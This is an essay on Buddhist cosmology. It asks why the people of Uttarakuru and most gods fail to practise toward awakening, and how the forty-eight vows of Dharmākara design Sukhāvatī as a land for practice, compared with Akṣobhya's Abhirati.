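Human beings in general can have all three, and the gods of the desire and form realms can have the last two, but the Kurus can have none. They are also incapable of "undiscipline", the corresponding commitment to wrongdoing, and of the gravest crimes, such as killing one's mother or father, which occur only on the other three continents.

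Vasubandhu next asks which of the ten bad courses of action occur in Uttarakuru. Only idle speech actually does. Some authorities count singing as idle speech, so the trees full of lutes and drums may lead to the only misconduct on the continent. Three more exist there only as potentials, evidently the mental ones of greed, malice and false view. If so, the Kurus still have greed, but it is dormant because nothing provokes it.

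Vasubandhu is stricter about the ten good courses. The three mental ones, such as freedom from greed, exist everywhere. The other seven, which include abstaining from killing, stealing and lying, are missing in the hells and Uttarakuru. Although the Kurus never kill or steal, he defines morality as *renouncing* immorality, and a person who has never considered stealing has not renounced it. On this view, the Kurus have harmless habits but lack the virtue that a monk or lay follower acquires by taking a vow.

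Theravāda authors give the Kurus more credit. Association for Insight Meditation's *Uttarakuru*, a dictionary entry on the Pali sources, reports that the *Visuddhimagga*, the school's manual of practice, attributes "natural virtue" to them. The subcommentator holds that they all go to heaven after death because they keep the five precepts by nature. In Dharma Pearls' translation, the Buddha also says they go to heaven, and he praises people who keep the ten good actions without being taught. He says they were born in Uttarakuru because they kept the same ten in earlier lives or gave generously to ascetics and the poor.

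In both traditions the Kurus are good people, but they do not reach awakening in Uttarakuru. They are reborn in heaven, where they face the same risks as any other god. They already have the unselfishness that Buddhists spend years cultivating, but it brings them no closer to nirvana. Vasubandhu even lists birth in Uttarakuru as an obstacle, along with birth in the hells, as a ghost or animal, or among the gods without perception.

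### Too little suffering, no teacher, or no resolve

The usual modern explanation for the lack of religious life is that the Kurus are too comfortable. *Basic Buddhist Concepts*, quoted in 500 Yojanas' *uttara kuru*, argues that a place where all wishes come true has no need of religion, and that the Buddha never appeared there because the people felt no need of the salvation he offered. Uttarakuru is also one of the states of existence that players climb through in a board game from the Sakya school of Tibetan Buddhism. According to UIA's *Northern-continent awareness of community*, Uttarakuru represents the happiest of the four human continents, gives no motive for leaving saṃsāra, and ends in "idyllic stultification".

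Comfort alone cannot explain the absence of religious life in Uttarakuru, though. The Buddha describes the gods of the Thirty-Three as happier than the Kurus, yet Sakka is a stream-enterer and Vasubandhu allows the gods two kinds of discipline. Buddhists also expect an age of plenty on our own continent in the time of Maitreya, the next Buddha, and look forward to practising in it.

The lack of a teacher has better support in the old texts, since the commentator on 9.21 gives it as his reason. Punnadhammo cites another commentarial passage that, for some purposes, treats all of Jambudvīpa as the central country where Buddhas teach and the other continents as borderlands. Birth in Uttarakuru would then count as one of the eight inopportune births, the one in outlying provinces that monks and nuns do not visit.

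Yet monks visited Uttarakuru, and the Association for Insight Meditation lists several occasions when the Buddha went there to collect alms. He would take the food to Anotatta, a lake in the Himalayas, where he bathed, ate, and spent the afternoon on the shore. During a famine in India, Moggallāna suggested that the monks go to Uttarakuru to eat. In these stories Uttarakuru is a reliable source of rice for people with psychic powers, but the Kurus who fill the bowls do not become disciples, even though the Buddha and his monks can reach them.

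The lack of a teacher explains only part of Vasubandhu's account. Without one, the Kurus cannot take vows, because a person has to receive vows from somebody else. But discipline from absorption requires only absorption, which hermits in Buddhist stories reach without a Buddha, as the Buddha's own first teachers did. If the Kurus cannot manage even this, they must also lack something in themselves.

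The commentator on the Vibhaṅga describes the Kurus as *acchandikā*, which the Association for Insight Meditation renders as "not ambitious". The word literally means that they lack *chanda*, the wish to do something, without which nobody starts to meditate or asks for a vow. Vasubandhu puts their condition among the obstacles that come with a particular birth, so it need not be a fault of character. On his account, a Kuru, like an animal, cannot decide to become a monk.

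The old texts therefore support the lack of a teacher and the lack of resolve as explanations more directly than the lack of suffering. The lack of suffering may still matter indirectly, since people who never age, fall ill or grieve have little reason to want anything different. The commentator makes a similar connection when he attributes the gods' poor mindfulness to their happiness, and the modern authors extend it to Uttarakuru. But this does not explain why some gods can practise despite their comfort while no Kurus can. One possible reason is that gods have something to fear. A god who sees his garlands wither may fall into hell, whereas a Kuru faces neither an early death nor a bad rebirth afterwards.

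Like the Kurus, a Buddhist monk lives without property, a wife or (traditionally) a settled home. But he gave these things up because he thinks they tie him to saṃsāra, and he has promised other people that he will do without them, whereas the Kurus never had them. The Kurus' good conduct depends heavily on where they live, since their trees supply clothes to everyone and even prevent incest. They might not behave as well in a place with private land and bad harvests.

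In one legend, Mandhāta, a king who ruled all the continents, brought people south from Uttarakuru, and the Kuru people of northern India claimed descent from them. According to Punnadhammo, the commentators describe the Kurus as sound in body and mind and remarkably careful in observing the precepts, and the Buddha gave some of his most profound discourses in their country. One of these was the long discourse on the foundations of mindfulness, a quality in which he ranked their ancestors below us. The story is partly a compliment to a local population and cannot prove much, but whoever told it evidently thought that the descendants of Uttarakuru's people could practise perfectly well once they lived elsewhere.

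## The higher heavens: gods who stall in meditation and gods who reach nirvana

Sakka practises when someone frightens him and the Kurus cannot decide to practise, but the gods of the form and formless realms have already practised a great deal, since only meditation leads to rebirth there. They have no interest in nymphs or palaces, yet most of them make no progress either, so sensual pleasure cannot be the only thing that keeps gods from awakening.

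### Intoxicated with concentration

The ordinary gods of these realms, those who have not reached at least stream-entry, feel no obvious pain. In his Tibetan manual *A Torch Lighting the Way to Freedom*, Dudjom Rinpoche writes that they become "intoxicated with concentration" and stop developing their good qualities. Once they have tasted absorption, they dare not be without it. But it eventually fades, the karma that sent them up runs out, and they fall back into the desire realm with no idea where they are going, like an arrow shot into the sky. He quotes a verse from the Indian poem *Letter to a Friend* warning that someone who has enjoyed Brahmā's bliss may later serve as firewood in Avīci, the worst hell.

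Jootla explains that meditative absorption suppresses hatred without uprooting it. A brahmā may go for aeons without any ill will and then feel it again as soon as he is reborn as a human or a lower god, and after one such life he can fall as far as the hells. Only insight into impermanence would uproot the hatred. In one discourse (Majjhima Nikāya 138), the monk Mahākaccāna says that a meditator's mind is "stuck internally" when it runs after the rapture and pleasure of absorption.

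The gods stay stuck for a very long time. The Buddha measures their lives in aeons, and says an aeon is longer than it would take to wear away a mountain of solid rock, about seven miles long, wide and high, by stroking it with a fine cloth once every hundred years. *(Nānā,karaṇa) Puggala Sutta 1* (Tan, 2008) gives the Buddha's figures for the four tiers of the form realm as 1, 2, 4 and 500 aeons, and Jootla gives 84,000 aeons for the highest gods of the formless realm.

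A god with this much time and no sign of ageing can easily conclude that he is eternal, or even that he made the world. The Buddha tells how this happened to Great Brahmā (Dīgha Nikāya 1). When a world begins to form again after its destruction, one being dies in a higher heaven and is reborn alone in an empty palace. After ages he grows lonely and wishes for company. Others from the same heaven happen to die just then and are reborn beside him. He concludes that his wish created them, and they believe it too, because he was there first. Eventually one of them is reborn as a human, learns to remember that life but none before it, and teaches people to worship a creator.

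The formless gods are worse placed because they have no ears and so cannot hear the Buddha teach. Jootla tells the story of Asita, a sage whom the Buddha's father called in to examine his newborn son. Asita foresaw that the child would become a Buddha, and wept. Because he had mastered the formless absorptions and would soon die, he could not avoid rebirth in the formless realm. He would miss the Buddha's teaching and was unlikely to meet another teacher for a very long time.

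Yet the Buddha taught that some people go on from these heavens to nirvana. In the discourse that Tan translates (Aṅguttara Nikāya 4.123), he compares two people who reach the same absorption and are reborn in the same heaven for the same lifespan. When that life ends, the ordinary person may be reborn in hell, as an animal or as a ghost, while the Buddha's disciple goes on to nirvana. Since their heaven and lifespan are the same, the difference must come from what each person brought there.

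### Gods who understood

Gods heard the Buddha's first sermon, near Varanasi, but this is poor evidence that gods can awaken. The listener who gained insight that day was a human being, Kauṇḍinya. The gods cheered at the end, and their cheer rose from the gods of the earth through the six heavens of the desire realm to the world of Brahmā.

Sakka is much better evidence. In Dīgha Nikāya 21 he asks the Buddha why gods, humans and other beings wish to live in peace and yet live in hatred. The Buddha answers that the cause is jealousy and avarice, which he traces to liking and disliking, then to desire, then to thinking, and finally to the mind's tendency to proliferate. When Sakka asks how to stop this proliferation, the Buddha tells him to pursue a feeling, whether pleasant, painful or neutral, only if doing so makes wholesome qualities grow. A god can use this advice, since it does not require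 him to be in pain or to give up every pleasure.

Sakka then admits that he once took such questions to human ascetics, who asked to become his pupils instead when they learned who he was. By the end of the conversation he has become a stream-enterer. He foresees that he will choose his next birth mindfully and go on practising, and that if he does not become an arhat in that life, he will reach nirvana from the highest of the Pure Abodes. Moggallāna's visit to his palace comes later, when Sakka has slipped back into idleness.

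The other clear case is a god named Subrahma, who was playing with his thousand nymphs when half of them vanished. He saw with his divine sight that they had died and gone to hell. Terrified that he and the rest would follow, he went to the Buddha and asked whether there was any release from fear. The Buddha replied that he saw no safety for anyone apart from awakening, restraint of the senses and letting go of everything. According to the Pali commentator, Subrahma and his five hundred remaining nymphs became stream-enterers.

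Both gods left heaven to find their teacher. Most of the gods in Jootla's essay do the same, arriving at the Buddha's monastery late at night and lighting it up with their bodies. Some find practice as hard as humans do. One, Kāmada, complains that contentment is hard to win, the mind is hard to compose, and the path is uneven and impassable. The Buddha agrees that it is difficult but says that some people do it anyway.

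The Buddha sometimes taught in heaven. The Pali commentators report that he spent three months in the Heaven of the Thirty-Three, explaining the Abhidhamma, the analytical part of his teaching, to his mother and a crowd of gods from many worlds. They add that only gods could have sat still for so long, which would make a heavenly body an advantage in this case. In that heaven's time, the three months lasted about three and a half minutes. Jootla thinks some gods probably go on to become non-returners or even arhats in the lower heavens, but she cannot cite a passage in the Pali scriptures to prove it.

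### Where the path can begin

In the sixth chapter of the *Abhidharmakośa*, Vasubandhu sets out where each stage of the path is possible. Korin (2010), in *Abhidharmakosa Karika Study*, quotes Pruden's translation of the commentary at length. Vasubandhu describes three steps, and even the quickest person needs a separate life for each:

1. The practitioner does a good deed out of a wish for liberation. Giving alms, undertaking a rule or studying a single verse is enough.
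2. The practitioner meditates on the Four Noble Truths (suffering, its cause, its end, and the path to its end) in four stages of increasing strength: Heat, the Summits, Patience and the Supreme Worldly Dharmas.
3. In sixteen moments the practitioner sees the truths directly, starting with the suffering of the desire realm, and normally becomes a stream-enterer.

Which of these a being can manage depends on where he lives:

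| Stage | Humans outside Uttarakuru | Gods of the six desire heavens | Gods of the form and formless realms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first deed done for liberation | Yes | No | No |
| Heat, the Summits and Patience | Yes | Only if they produced them earlier, as humans | No |
| The Supreme Worldly Dharmas and stream-entry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arhatship | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row depends on two qualities, disgust with existence and intelligence. The gods lack the disgust, beings in hell lack the intelligence, and the people of Uttarakuru lack both. This judges the Kurus more harshly than any Pali source does. Vasubandhu also says that anyone who has reached Patience can never be reborn in the hells or other painful realms, in Uttarakuru, among the gods without perception, or as Great Brahmā.

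Vasubandhu rules out stream-entry in the formless realm because nobody there can hear, and because seeing the truths begins with the suffering of the desire realm. The gods of the form realm can hear, but he rules it out there too because its ordinary inhabitants are entirely given over to the bliss of absorption and have no painful sensations. Without pain, they cannot feel the disgust needed to enter the path. His word for this disgust in the verse is *saṃvega*, the same shock that Moggallāna gave Sakka by shaking his palace.

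Vasubandhu adds a line of scripture, "Here one undertakes, and there one achieves", spoken about five kinds of people who start the path in this world and complete it in a higher one. The line proves that some people finish the path above but not that nobody starts it there, so the rule that nobody does depends on the argument from pain. That argument has a weakness too, because he has already said that the gods of the desire realm lack disgust, yet he allows them to become stream-enterers. Presumably they can because they felt disgust earlier, as humans, and their heaven still contains enough trouble to revive it, as Subrahma's certainly does.

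Theravāda commentators disagree with Vasubandhu's claim that a god in the form realm cannot become a stream-enterer there. In one of Jootla's stories, a brahmā is sure that no ascetic can reach his world, until the Buddha appears sitting in the air above his head, giving off flames. Four of the Buddha's leading disciples then arrive and surround the brahmā. One of them, Moggallāna, asks the brahmā whether he still holds his old opinion, and the brahmā admits that he can no longer call himself permanent. According to the commentator, the Buddha then preached to the brahmā, who became a stream-enterer. The discourse itself includes only the change of opinion, so it does not settle the dispute.

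The two sides seem to differ over what can cause the shock. Vasubandhu requires painful feeling, or at least a life that contains some. In the Theravāda stories, a teacher can cause it by making a brahmā see that he is neither supreme nor safe. Sikhin, a Buddha of an earlier age, once took a disciple to a brahmā world, where the audience was offended that a mere disciple should preach to them. Sikhin told him to "agitate them exceedingly". The disciple kept preaching while his body vanished and reappeared, and the brahmās began to pay attention. Even in this account, the brahmās needed a visiting teacher, and Buddhas rarely visit.

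Some beings can therefore awaken in a heaven, even under Vasubandhu's stricter rule. Few begin the path there, because they have so little reason to want a way out, but those already on it can continue.

A stream-enterer may spend a very long time in the heavens. The *Mahāvibhāṣā*, a treatise of the Sarvāstivāda school, interprets the limit of seven more births as up to seven among the gods and seven among humans. *Dharmasri on the Sixteen Degrees of Comprehension* (Hurvitz, 1979) summarises a dispute in the treatise over whether the life in which a person enters the stream counts as one of the seven. Both sides discuss people who enter the stream as gods, so they evidently thought this possible. Seven full lives in the highest heaven of the desire realm would last about 64.5 billion human years. That would greatly delay nirvana, but a stream-enterer cannot fall into hell afterwards.

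### The Pure Abodes

The best heavens for practice are the five Pure Abodes, at the top of the form realm. Their Pali names, from lowest to highest, are Aviha (Durable), Atappa (Serene), Sudassa (Beautiful), Sudassī (Clear Sighted) and Akaniṭṭha (Highest), in Jootla's translation. Only non-returners are born there, people who have given up ill will and the desire for sensual pleasure.

Non-returners reach these five heavens by a special exercise in the fourth absorption. The meditator enters it with a mind free of defilement, leaves it, re-enters it in the ordinary way, and then returns to the undefiled kind, making each stay shorter until the two alternate moment by moment. The weakest form takes three moments and the stronger forms take six, nine, twelve or fifteen, and each form corresponds to one of the five heavens. Vasubandhu doubts that anyone but a Buddha can switch so fast, and thinks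 other people alternate longer periods. On another view, the five heavens correspond to five strengths of character, with faith at the bottom and wisdom at the top.

Non-returners bound for the form realm differ in how quickly they reach nirvana. Some reach it between death and rebirth, some after being reborn there, and some only after rising through several heavens, either skipping some or being reborn in each in turn. The Abhidharma scholars multiplied these possibilities by heaven, temperament, ability and degree of detachment, and counted 12,960 kinds of non-returner in the form realm alone.

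According to Vasubandhu, saints reborn in the higher realms cannot fall away from what they have achieved, because two lives of practice have matured their faculties. The Sarvāstivāda held that some human arhats can fall, since their concentration depends on conditions such as good health, enough supplies and a suitable place to live. An advanced practitioner is therefore safer in a heaven without illness or shortage.

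The path to nirvana through the form realm is not necessarily quicker than the one through the desire realm. According to the commentary that Korin quotes, a saint who returns to the desire realm for another life and becomes a non-returner there will reach nirvana before he dies, because the suffering around him disgusts him so intensely. One who becomes a non-returner in the form realm may go on to the formless heavens first. The Pali commentators say that Brahmā Sahampati, who lives in the Pure Abodes, became a non-returner under an earlier Buddha, and he was still there when Śākyamuni awakened.

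When the newly awakened Buddha hesitated, thinking that nobody would understand him, the brahmā Sahampati came down and begged him to teach for the sake of those "with little dust in their eyes". Another brahmā brought a riddle to the monk Kumāra Kassapa, who became an arhat when the Buddha explained it to him. Hatthaka, a disciple who had been reborn in Aviha, came back to visit the Buddha and kept sinking to the ground because his new body was too fine to stand. The Buddha told him to make a coarser one.

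As the Buddha lay dying, the lower gods wept and tore their hair. The gods free from craving, whom Jootla identifies as brahmās from the Pure Abodes, endured it patiently and said that all compounded things are impermanent.

### Gods who had heard the teaching before

Many gods fall between the non-returners and the complete beginners. They knew the Buddha's teaching as humans but never reached stream-entry. In *AN 9.19 Devatāsutta*, translated by Sujato, nine groups of these gods visit the Buddha in one night, and each group confesses how it treated the monks and nuns who came to its door.

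The first group stood up but did not bow. The second bowed but offered no seat, and the third offered a seat but did not share what they could. The fourth gave generously but did not stay for the teaching. The fifth sat down but did not listen, the sixth listened but did not memorise, the seventh memorised but did not think about the meaning, and the eighth understood everything but did not practise it. All eight groups are full of remorse at having been reborn in "a lesser realm". The ninth group did everything, including the practice, and were reborn in a higher realm with no regrets.

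The gods remember their human lives and feel remorse despite their comfort. But they complain about their rank in heaven, and none mentions having missed nirvana. The Buddha does not report giving them any instruction. He turns to his monks, points out the roots of trees and the empty huts, and tells them to practise absorption now so that they will not have regrets later, as those gods do. Absorption also leads to the form realm, where others become intoxicated with it, so the monks would need insight as well.

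People who practised as humans may still lose sight of the teaching once they are reborn in a heaven. In 84000's *The Application of Mindfulness of the Sacred Dharma* (2021), a translated scripture, a monk surveys the Heaven Free from Strife (the Yāma heaven), one level above the Thirty-Three. Its ruler, Musulundha, follows the Dharma and is a thousand times superior to Sakka. People earn rebirth in the first of its twenty-seven regions by keeping strict discipline and avoiding even the smallest misdeed. As humans they also saw the world correctly, as impermanent, painful, empty and without a self.

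Music wakes the newborn gods as if from a deep sleep. The songs and drums carry for eighty thousand leagues, and the songs teach the Dharma. No heaven described so far reminds its newcomers of the Dharma so promptly. The gods get up, begin to shine, and go cheerfully to a pleasure grove with a hundred thousand companions. They ride through the sky on flying trees and play with goddesses on riverbanks where the sand is made of pearls. The monk observes that everything they see enraptures them, and that extreme attachment to the five senses is carrying them down "the river of cyclic existence".

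The monk expects the gods' discipline to serve them eventually as a bridge out of saṃsāra, so he does not consider it wasted. But he says that discipline only makes a person a god, and that reaching nirvana takes wisdom. He explains that he describes the pleasures of heaven at such length partly so that people with insight will ask what they themselves can expect if mere discipline earns all this, and will lose their fondness for saṃsāra. The gods have heard the songs too, but they have gone to the park. The description is meant for human beings, who can still act on it.

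## The design of Sukhāvatī: the forty-eight vows

Sukhāvatī, unlike the heavens, was designed as a place for practice. The *Larger Sukhāvatīvyūha*, usually called the *Larger Sutra* in English, presents its designer's plan as forty-eight vows, many of which address the same problems that hold back the gods and the Kurus.

### A survey of 2.1 billion worlds

Śākyamuni tells the story to his attendant Ānanda. In the remote past a king hears a Buddha named Lokeśvararāja teach, gives up his throne and becomes the monk Dharmākara, "Storehouse of the Dharma". He praises his teacher in verse and announces that he too will become a Buddha, with a land "like nirvana itself". Then he asks which practices produce such a land. In Inagaki and Stewart's translation, Lokeśvararāja replies that Dharmākara should know this himself. Dharmākara says that it is far beyond him and asks how other Buddhas produced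 their lands.

Lokeśvararāja encourages Dharmākara, saying that a man who keeps bailing out the ocean with a pint measure will reach the bottom after many kalpas and find treasure there. He then describes 210 koṭis of Buddha-fields (2.1 billion, if a koṭi has its usual value of ten million) and shows them all to Dharmākara. He covers the good and bad features of these fields and the good and bad character of the gods and humans who live in them, so Dharmākara can also learn what to leave out.

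Dharmākara reflects for five kalpas and chooses his practices. Ānanda asks how long people lived in Lokeśvararāja's land, perhaps wondering whether the teacher was still alive by then, and Śākyamuni answers that Lokeśvararāja lived for forty-two kalpas. In the *Assembly of the Immeasurable Life Tathāgata*, an English translation of the monk Bodhiruci's early eighth-century Chinese version, the lessons alone take a hundred million years. Śākyamuni also says there that Dharmākara's land surpasses every land he studied.

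When Dharmākara reports back, Lokeśvararāja tells him to announce his plan in public, so that other bodhisattvas can follow it and fulfil vows of their own. Dharmākara recites the forty-eight vows and asks the universe to shake if they will come true. It shakes, flowers fall, and a voice in the sky tells him he will succeed.

To fulfil his vows, Dharmākara practises generosity, patience, meditation and the other bodhisattva virtues for innumerable kalpas. He is reborn as a rich man, as a king, as ruler of one or another of the six heavens of the desire realm, and even as a Brahmā king. He uses these positions to honour Buddhas and make offerings to them, whereas Sakka, who also rules one of the desire-realm heavens, used his to build a palace.

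At the end Ānanda asks whether Dharmākara has become a Buddha. Śākyamuni says that Dharmākara became the Buddha Amitāyus, or Amitābha, about ten kalpas ago and now lives in a land 100,000 koṭis of worlds (a million million) to the west.

### Why his Buddhahood counts as proof

The vows share one form. Dharmākara names a defect and declares that if his land still has it when he attains Buddhahood, "may I not attain perfect enlightenment". The first vow concerns the three lowest births, and believers reason from it as follows:

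1. If the land contains a hell, a realm of ghosts or a realm of animals, Dharmākara does not become a Buddha.
2. Dharmākara has become a Buddha.
3. Therefore the land contains none of these.

The same argument works for the other forty-seven vows. The Chinese Pure Land master Shandao (613–681) used it to assure people that Amitābha will admit them.

The argument that Dharmākara's vows have been fulfilled is valid, but its premises are open to doubt. People accept that he has become a Buddha on Śākyamuni's word. The premise that he would not become one unless his vows were fulfilled also needs some explanation, because refusing Buddhahood until a condition holds does not bring the condition about. The sutra's explanation is that the merit from Dharmākara's long practice produces both his Buddhahood and the land, so neither comes without the other.

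Ānanda raises a related difficulty. The land has no Mount Sumeru, so he asks what supports the two heavens that rest on it elsewhere. The Buddha asks in turn what supports the Yāma heaven, which floats above the mountain in any world. Ānanda replies that the effects of karma are inconceivable, and the Buddha says that the same goes for the worlds of the Buddhas. (Ānanda then explains that he had no doubts himself and was asking for the benefit of later generations.)

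The oldest Chinese version is more explicit that Dharmākara must get the land right before he can become a Buddha. *An Annotated English Translation of the Twenty-four Vows in the Earliest Version* (Xiao 2018) gives the closing formula as "Only if this aspiration is fulfilled, will I attain Buddhahood", followed by a refusal of Buddhahood otherwise, similar to the one in the later version.

### What the vows provide

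Dharmākara does not arrange his vows by subject, but most of them fall into a few groups:

| Purpose | Vows | What Dharmākara requires |
|---|---|---|
| Harms removed | 1, 2, 16 | No hells, ghosts or animals; nobody falls to such a birth after dying there; nobody even hears of wrongdoing |
| Equal appearance | 3, 4, 21 | Everyone is golden, equally beautiful, and has the thirty-two bodily marks of a great being |
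| Needs met without labour | 38 | Clothes appear at a wish and never need sewing, bleaching, dyeing or washing |
| Faculties for learning | 5–9, 46 | Memory of past lives; sight and hearing across countless worlds; knowledge of other minds; instant travel; any teaching heard on request |
| Attachment removed | 10, 39 | No thoughts of self-attachment; happiness like that of a monk free of all passions |
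| Progress guaranteed | 11, 22 | Everyone is certain of nirvana; visiting bodhisattvas come within one life of Buddhahood |
| Long life | 15 | No limit on lifespan, except for those who choose to shorten it |
| A lasting teacher | 12, 13 | No limit on Amitābha's light or lifespan |
| Admission | 17–20 | Buddhas everywhere praise his name; people who meet certain conditions are born in the land |
| Help for people elsewhere | 33–37, 41–45, 47, 48 | Benefits for those in other worlds who hear his name or see his light |

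The other twelve deal with the number of disciples, offerings to other Buddhas, the strength and eloquence of the bodhisattvas, and the splendour of the place.

Only a few of the vows concern comfort. Even vow 38, on clothing, has a monastic character, since the robes are the kind that Buddhas prescribe. In Bodhiruci's version, Dharmākara compares them to the robes that appear on a man when a Buddha ordains him with the words "Come, bhikṣu" ("Come, monk").

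Vow 39 makes a monk's happiness the standard. In Aśvaghoṣa's poem, Ānanda tells Nanda that heavenly pleasures cannot satisfy desire. Dharmākara addresses this problem by giving people pleasure without desire. Bodhiruci's wording connects the two vows on clothing and happiness more closely, since people receive whatever they need and feel the peace of monks who have ended their defilements. His version is also stricter about the self, since under its vow 10 nobody in the land has even a notion of a self or of anything belonging to one. The Kurus also lack the idea of property, but they keep the greed that Vasubandhu describes as dormant, which Dharmākara aims to remove.

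The sight and memory promised in vows 5 to 9 would have prevented some of the gods' mistakes. Someone who remembers at least a hundred thousand koṭis of nayutas of kalpas (a nayuta is another huge number) could not easily mistake himself for a creator, as Great Brahmā does.

A god is safe from a lower birth only while he stays in heaven. Vows 2 and 15 remove this danger for the inhabitants of Sukhāvatī. Under vow 15 nobody there has to die, though bodhisattvas may leave to help others, and vow 2 protects anyone who does die from a lower birth. In the earliest version, the eighth vow explicitly extends this protection to bodhisattvas who choose rebirth in another Buddha's land.

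### The eight obstacles, one at a time

Describing the finished land, Śākyamuni says it has no hells, ghosts or animals "nor other adverse conditions". The last phrase probably refers to the rest of the eight inopportune births. Whether or not Dharmākara had that list in mind, his vows cover nearly all of it.

The first two vows remove the obstacles of the hells, the ghosts and the animals. Birth among the long-lived gods is an obstacle because those gods lack an active mind or ears. People in Sukhāvatī live longer than any god, but vow 7 gives them the hearing to follow at least a hundred thousand koṭis of nayutas of Buddhas, and a memory for what they teach. With this hearing and a resident Buddha, nobody is cut off from the teaching as people in an outlying province are. Vow 13 deals with the eighth obstacle, the lack of a Buddha, by giving Amitābha a lifespan without limit.

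Vows 5 and 6 make wrong view hard to maintain, since people in the land remember their earlier lives and can see into other worlds. Dullness is not an obstacle because they retain everything they hear, and vow 30 also gives bodhisattvas there unlimited wisdom and eloquence.

Jootla's argument about the heavens suggests a further requirement, that inhabitants have a reason to begin the path. None of the vows provides pain, which Vasubandhu thought necessary. Vow 11 guarantees that everybody will reach nirvana, but it does not specify what will make them want to. Some of the motivation comes from the land itself, where the trees, water and music all teach. The inhabitants also bring some with them, since people must want to be born in Sukhāvatī, and those who come under vow 19 have already resolved to reach awakening. By Vasubandhu's rule for gods who began the path as humans, such newcomers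 should do well. It is less clear how he would have classed someone who arrives under vow 18 mainly because the place sounds pleasant.

### Who gets in

The eighteenth vow became the most important of the forty-eight in Japan. In it, Dharmākara promises birth in his land to anyone who sincerely and joyfully trusts in him, wants to be born there, and thinks of him "even ten times". He excludes only those who abuse the Dharma and commit the five grave offences, which are usually listed as killing one's mother, one's father or an arhat, injuring a Buddha, and splitting the monastic community. In the *Contemplation Sutra*, even people who have committed these offences are born there if a teacher finds them before they die and they call on Amitābha ten times.

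Vows 19 and 20 require more. Under vow 19, Amitābha comes with a company of sages at death to meet anyone who resolves to reach awakening, does good deeds and sincerely wants to be born in the land. Under vow 20, anyone who hears his name, concentrates on the land and dedicates the merit of good deeds to being born there will eventually succeed. Bodhiruci's version of vow 18 also requires more than the usual one, because people must dedicate all their roots of virtue to birth in the land, though ten thoughts may still be enough.

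The early versions have only twenty-four vows, and their conditions are stricter still. Three of the vows in the oldest one, as Xiao translates them, describe three groups of people:

- **Vow 7** is for those who follow the bodhisattva path and practise its six perfections, and for monks who keep the precepts, give up sexual desire and constantly wish for the land. Amitābha fetches them when they die, and they reach non-retrogression at once.
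- **Vow 6** is for lay people who give alms, walk round stupas (relic mounds), burn incense, scatter flowers, light lamps, hang up silks, feed monks, and build stupas and temples. They must also give up lust and observe a fast. They are born in the land as bodhisattvas.
- **Vow 5** is for those who did evil in earlier lives. On hearing Amitābha's name they must repent, do good, keep the precepts and go on wishing for birth in his land.

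The invitation extends to "species that flit and wriggle", which presumably means insects and worms. It is hard to see how they could keep the precepts, but vow 4 requires only that they hear the name and rejoice with a kind heart. Faith was therefore a way in from the start, as far as the Chinese evidence goes, and its role later grew. In the early list, non-retrogression appears only in vow 7, as a reward for the most strenuous group, whereas vow 11 in the later list makes everyone in the land certain of nirvana.

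The standard of happiness also changed between the early twenty-four vows and the later forty-eight. In the third early vow, Dharmākara promises houses, clothes and food like those of the king of the sixth heaven, and in the ninth he promises that people will look like that heaven's gods. The fourteenth, which is not among the forty-eight, promises jewelled bowls that fill with food at mealtimes and vanish afterwards. None of the twenty-four makes a monk's contentment the standard.

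Xiao argues that nothing supports the view, held by most scholars, that Indian Buddhists began with something like these twenty-four vows and expanded them to forty-eight. Several of the early vows each combine two or three of the later ones, and many use expressions found throughout this one Chinese text, so Xiao thinks the translator rewrote the list to stress good conduct and the bodhisattva path. The combined vows are good evidence of editing, although an Indian editor could also have combined them. The vocabulary is weaker evidence, since a translator will use his favourite phrases even for ideas already in the source text. If Xiao is right, some of the vows' strictness reflects Chinese taste, and there is less evidence that the path grew steadily easier in India.

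### Abhirati, the eastern land

A better comparison may be Abhirati, the land of the Buddha Akṣobhya, the "Unperturbed", far to the east. A scripture about him, the *Akṣobhyavyūha*, was translated into Chinese by 186. Nattier (2000), in *The Realm of Aksobhya*, argues that it belongs to an earlier stage of Pure Land thought, on which Amitābha's followers built. It does not mention Amitābha, whereas the *Smaller Sukhāvatīvyūha* mentions Akṣobhya and correctly places him in the east. This suggests that the *Akṣobhyavyūha* came first, but the oldest *Larger Sutra* may have been translated into Chinese almost as early, and Nattier concedes that Chinese translations cannot settle the order of events in India. *More Missing Pieces of Early Pure Land Buddhism* (Strauch 2010) adds evidence from Gandhāra, in the north-west of the Indian world, where an early Mahāyāna scripture mentions Akṣobhya and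 Abhirati.

This founder is also a monk who makes his vows before a Buddha, but his Buddha, Great Eyes, tries to discourage him, warning that a bodhisattva may never bear malice towards any living being and that this is very hard. The monk promises never to be angry again, which gives him his name. Most of his vows concern his own conduct. He will become a monk in every life, live under the harshest ascetic rules, and preach without attachment to his audience. Later he gives away parts of his body.

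He also stakes something different on his vows, saying that if he breaks them he will be breaking faith with all the Buddhas now teaching. This was a grave thing to say in a culture where a pledge to one's teacher was sacred, but it does not let us infer the state of the land from his Buddhahood.

Abhirati is an improved version of our world. It has human beings, heavens and even a Māra, the tempter, though he leaves people alone. It has no mountains and none of the three lower births. Clothes grow on trees, food appears when people think of it, and nobody buys or sells anything. A staircase joins the human realm to the Heaven of the Thirty-Three, and the gods come down it because Akṣobhya is in the human realm.

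The inhabitants of Abhirati sound much like the Kurus. Akṣobhya gives them no rules against wrongdoing, because nobody there would think of doing wrong. But they awaken in enormous numbers, and those who need four sermons to become arhats are considered slow. If an easy life and harmless habits were enough to prevent practice, Abhirati should have no more awakenings than Uttarakuru. The comparison therefore favours the commentator who blamed the lack of practice in Uttarakuru on the absence of a Buddha. It is not conclusive, because people have to earn their way into Abhirati and arrive with better habits of mind.

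For most of the scripture, rebirth in Akṣobhya's land requires merit and celibacy. When a monk in the audience says that he would like to be born there, Śākyamuni tells him that a deluded man with a lustful mind cannot be. The scripture offers an easier way only near the end, which is to accept, memorise and spread the scripture itself. Nattier argues that it describes the land mainly to persuade bodhisattvas to copy Akṣobhya's conduct and eventually produce lands of their own. Lokeśvararāja has the same hope for Dharmākara's listeners.

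Nattier thinks Indian Buddhists imagined pure lands because ambitious bodhisattvas needed them, whereas an older view holds that they were a concession to lay people who could not manage anything harder. A future Buddha had to gather merit by serving countless Buddhas, but a world can have only one Buddha at a time, and the next in ours will be Maitreya, billions of years from now. Other worlds gave bodhisattvas more Buddhas to serve and, eventually, a place to become Buddhas themselves. Bodhisattvas in Abhirati, Akṣobhya's pure land, therefore become safe from falling back, but they must go on to become Buddhas in other worlds, as Akṣobhya did in his. The evidence for Nattier's explanation is indirect, since the first stages of this development left no texts, but the explanation fits the *Akṣobhyavyūha* much better than the older view does.

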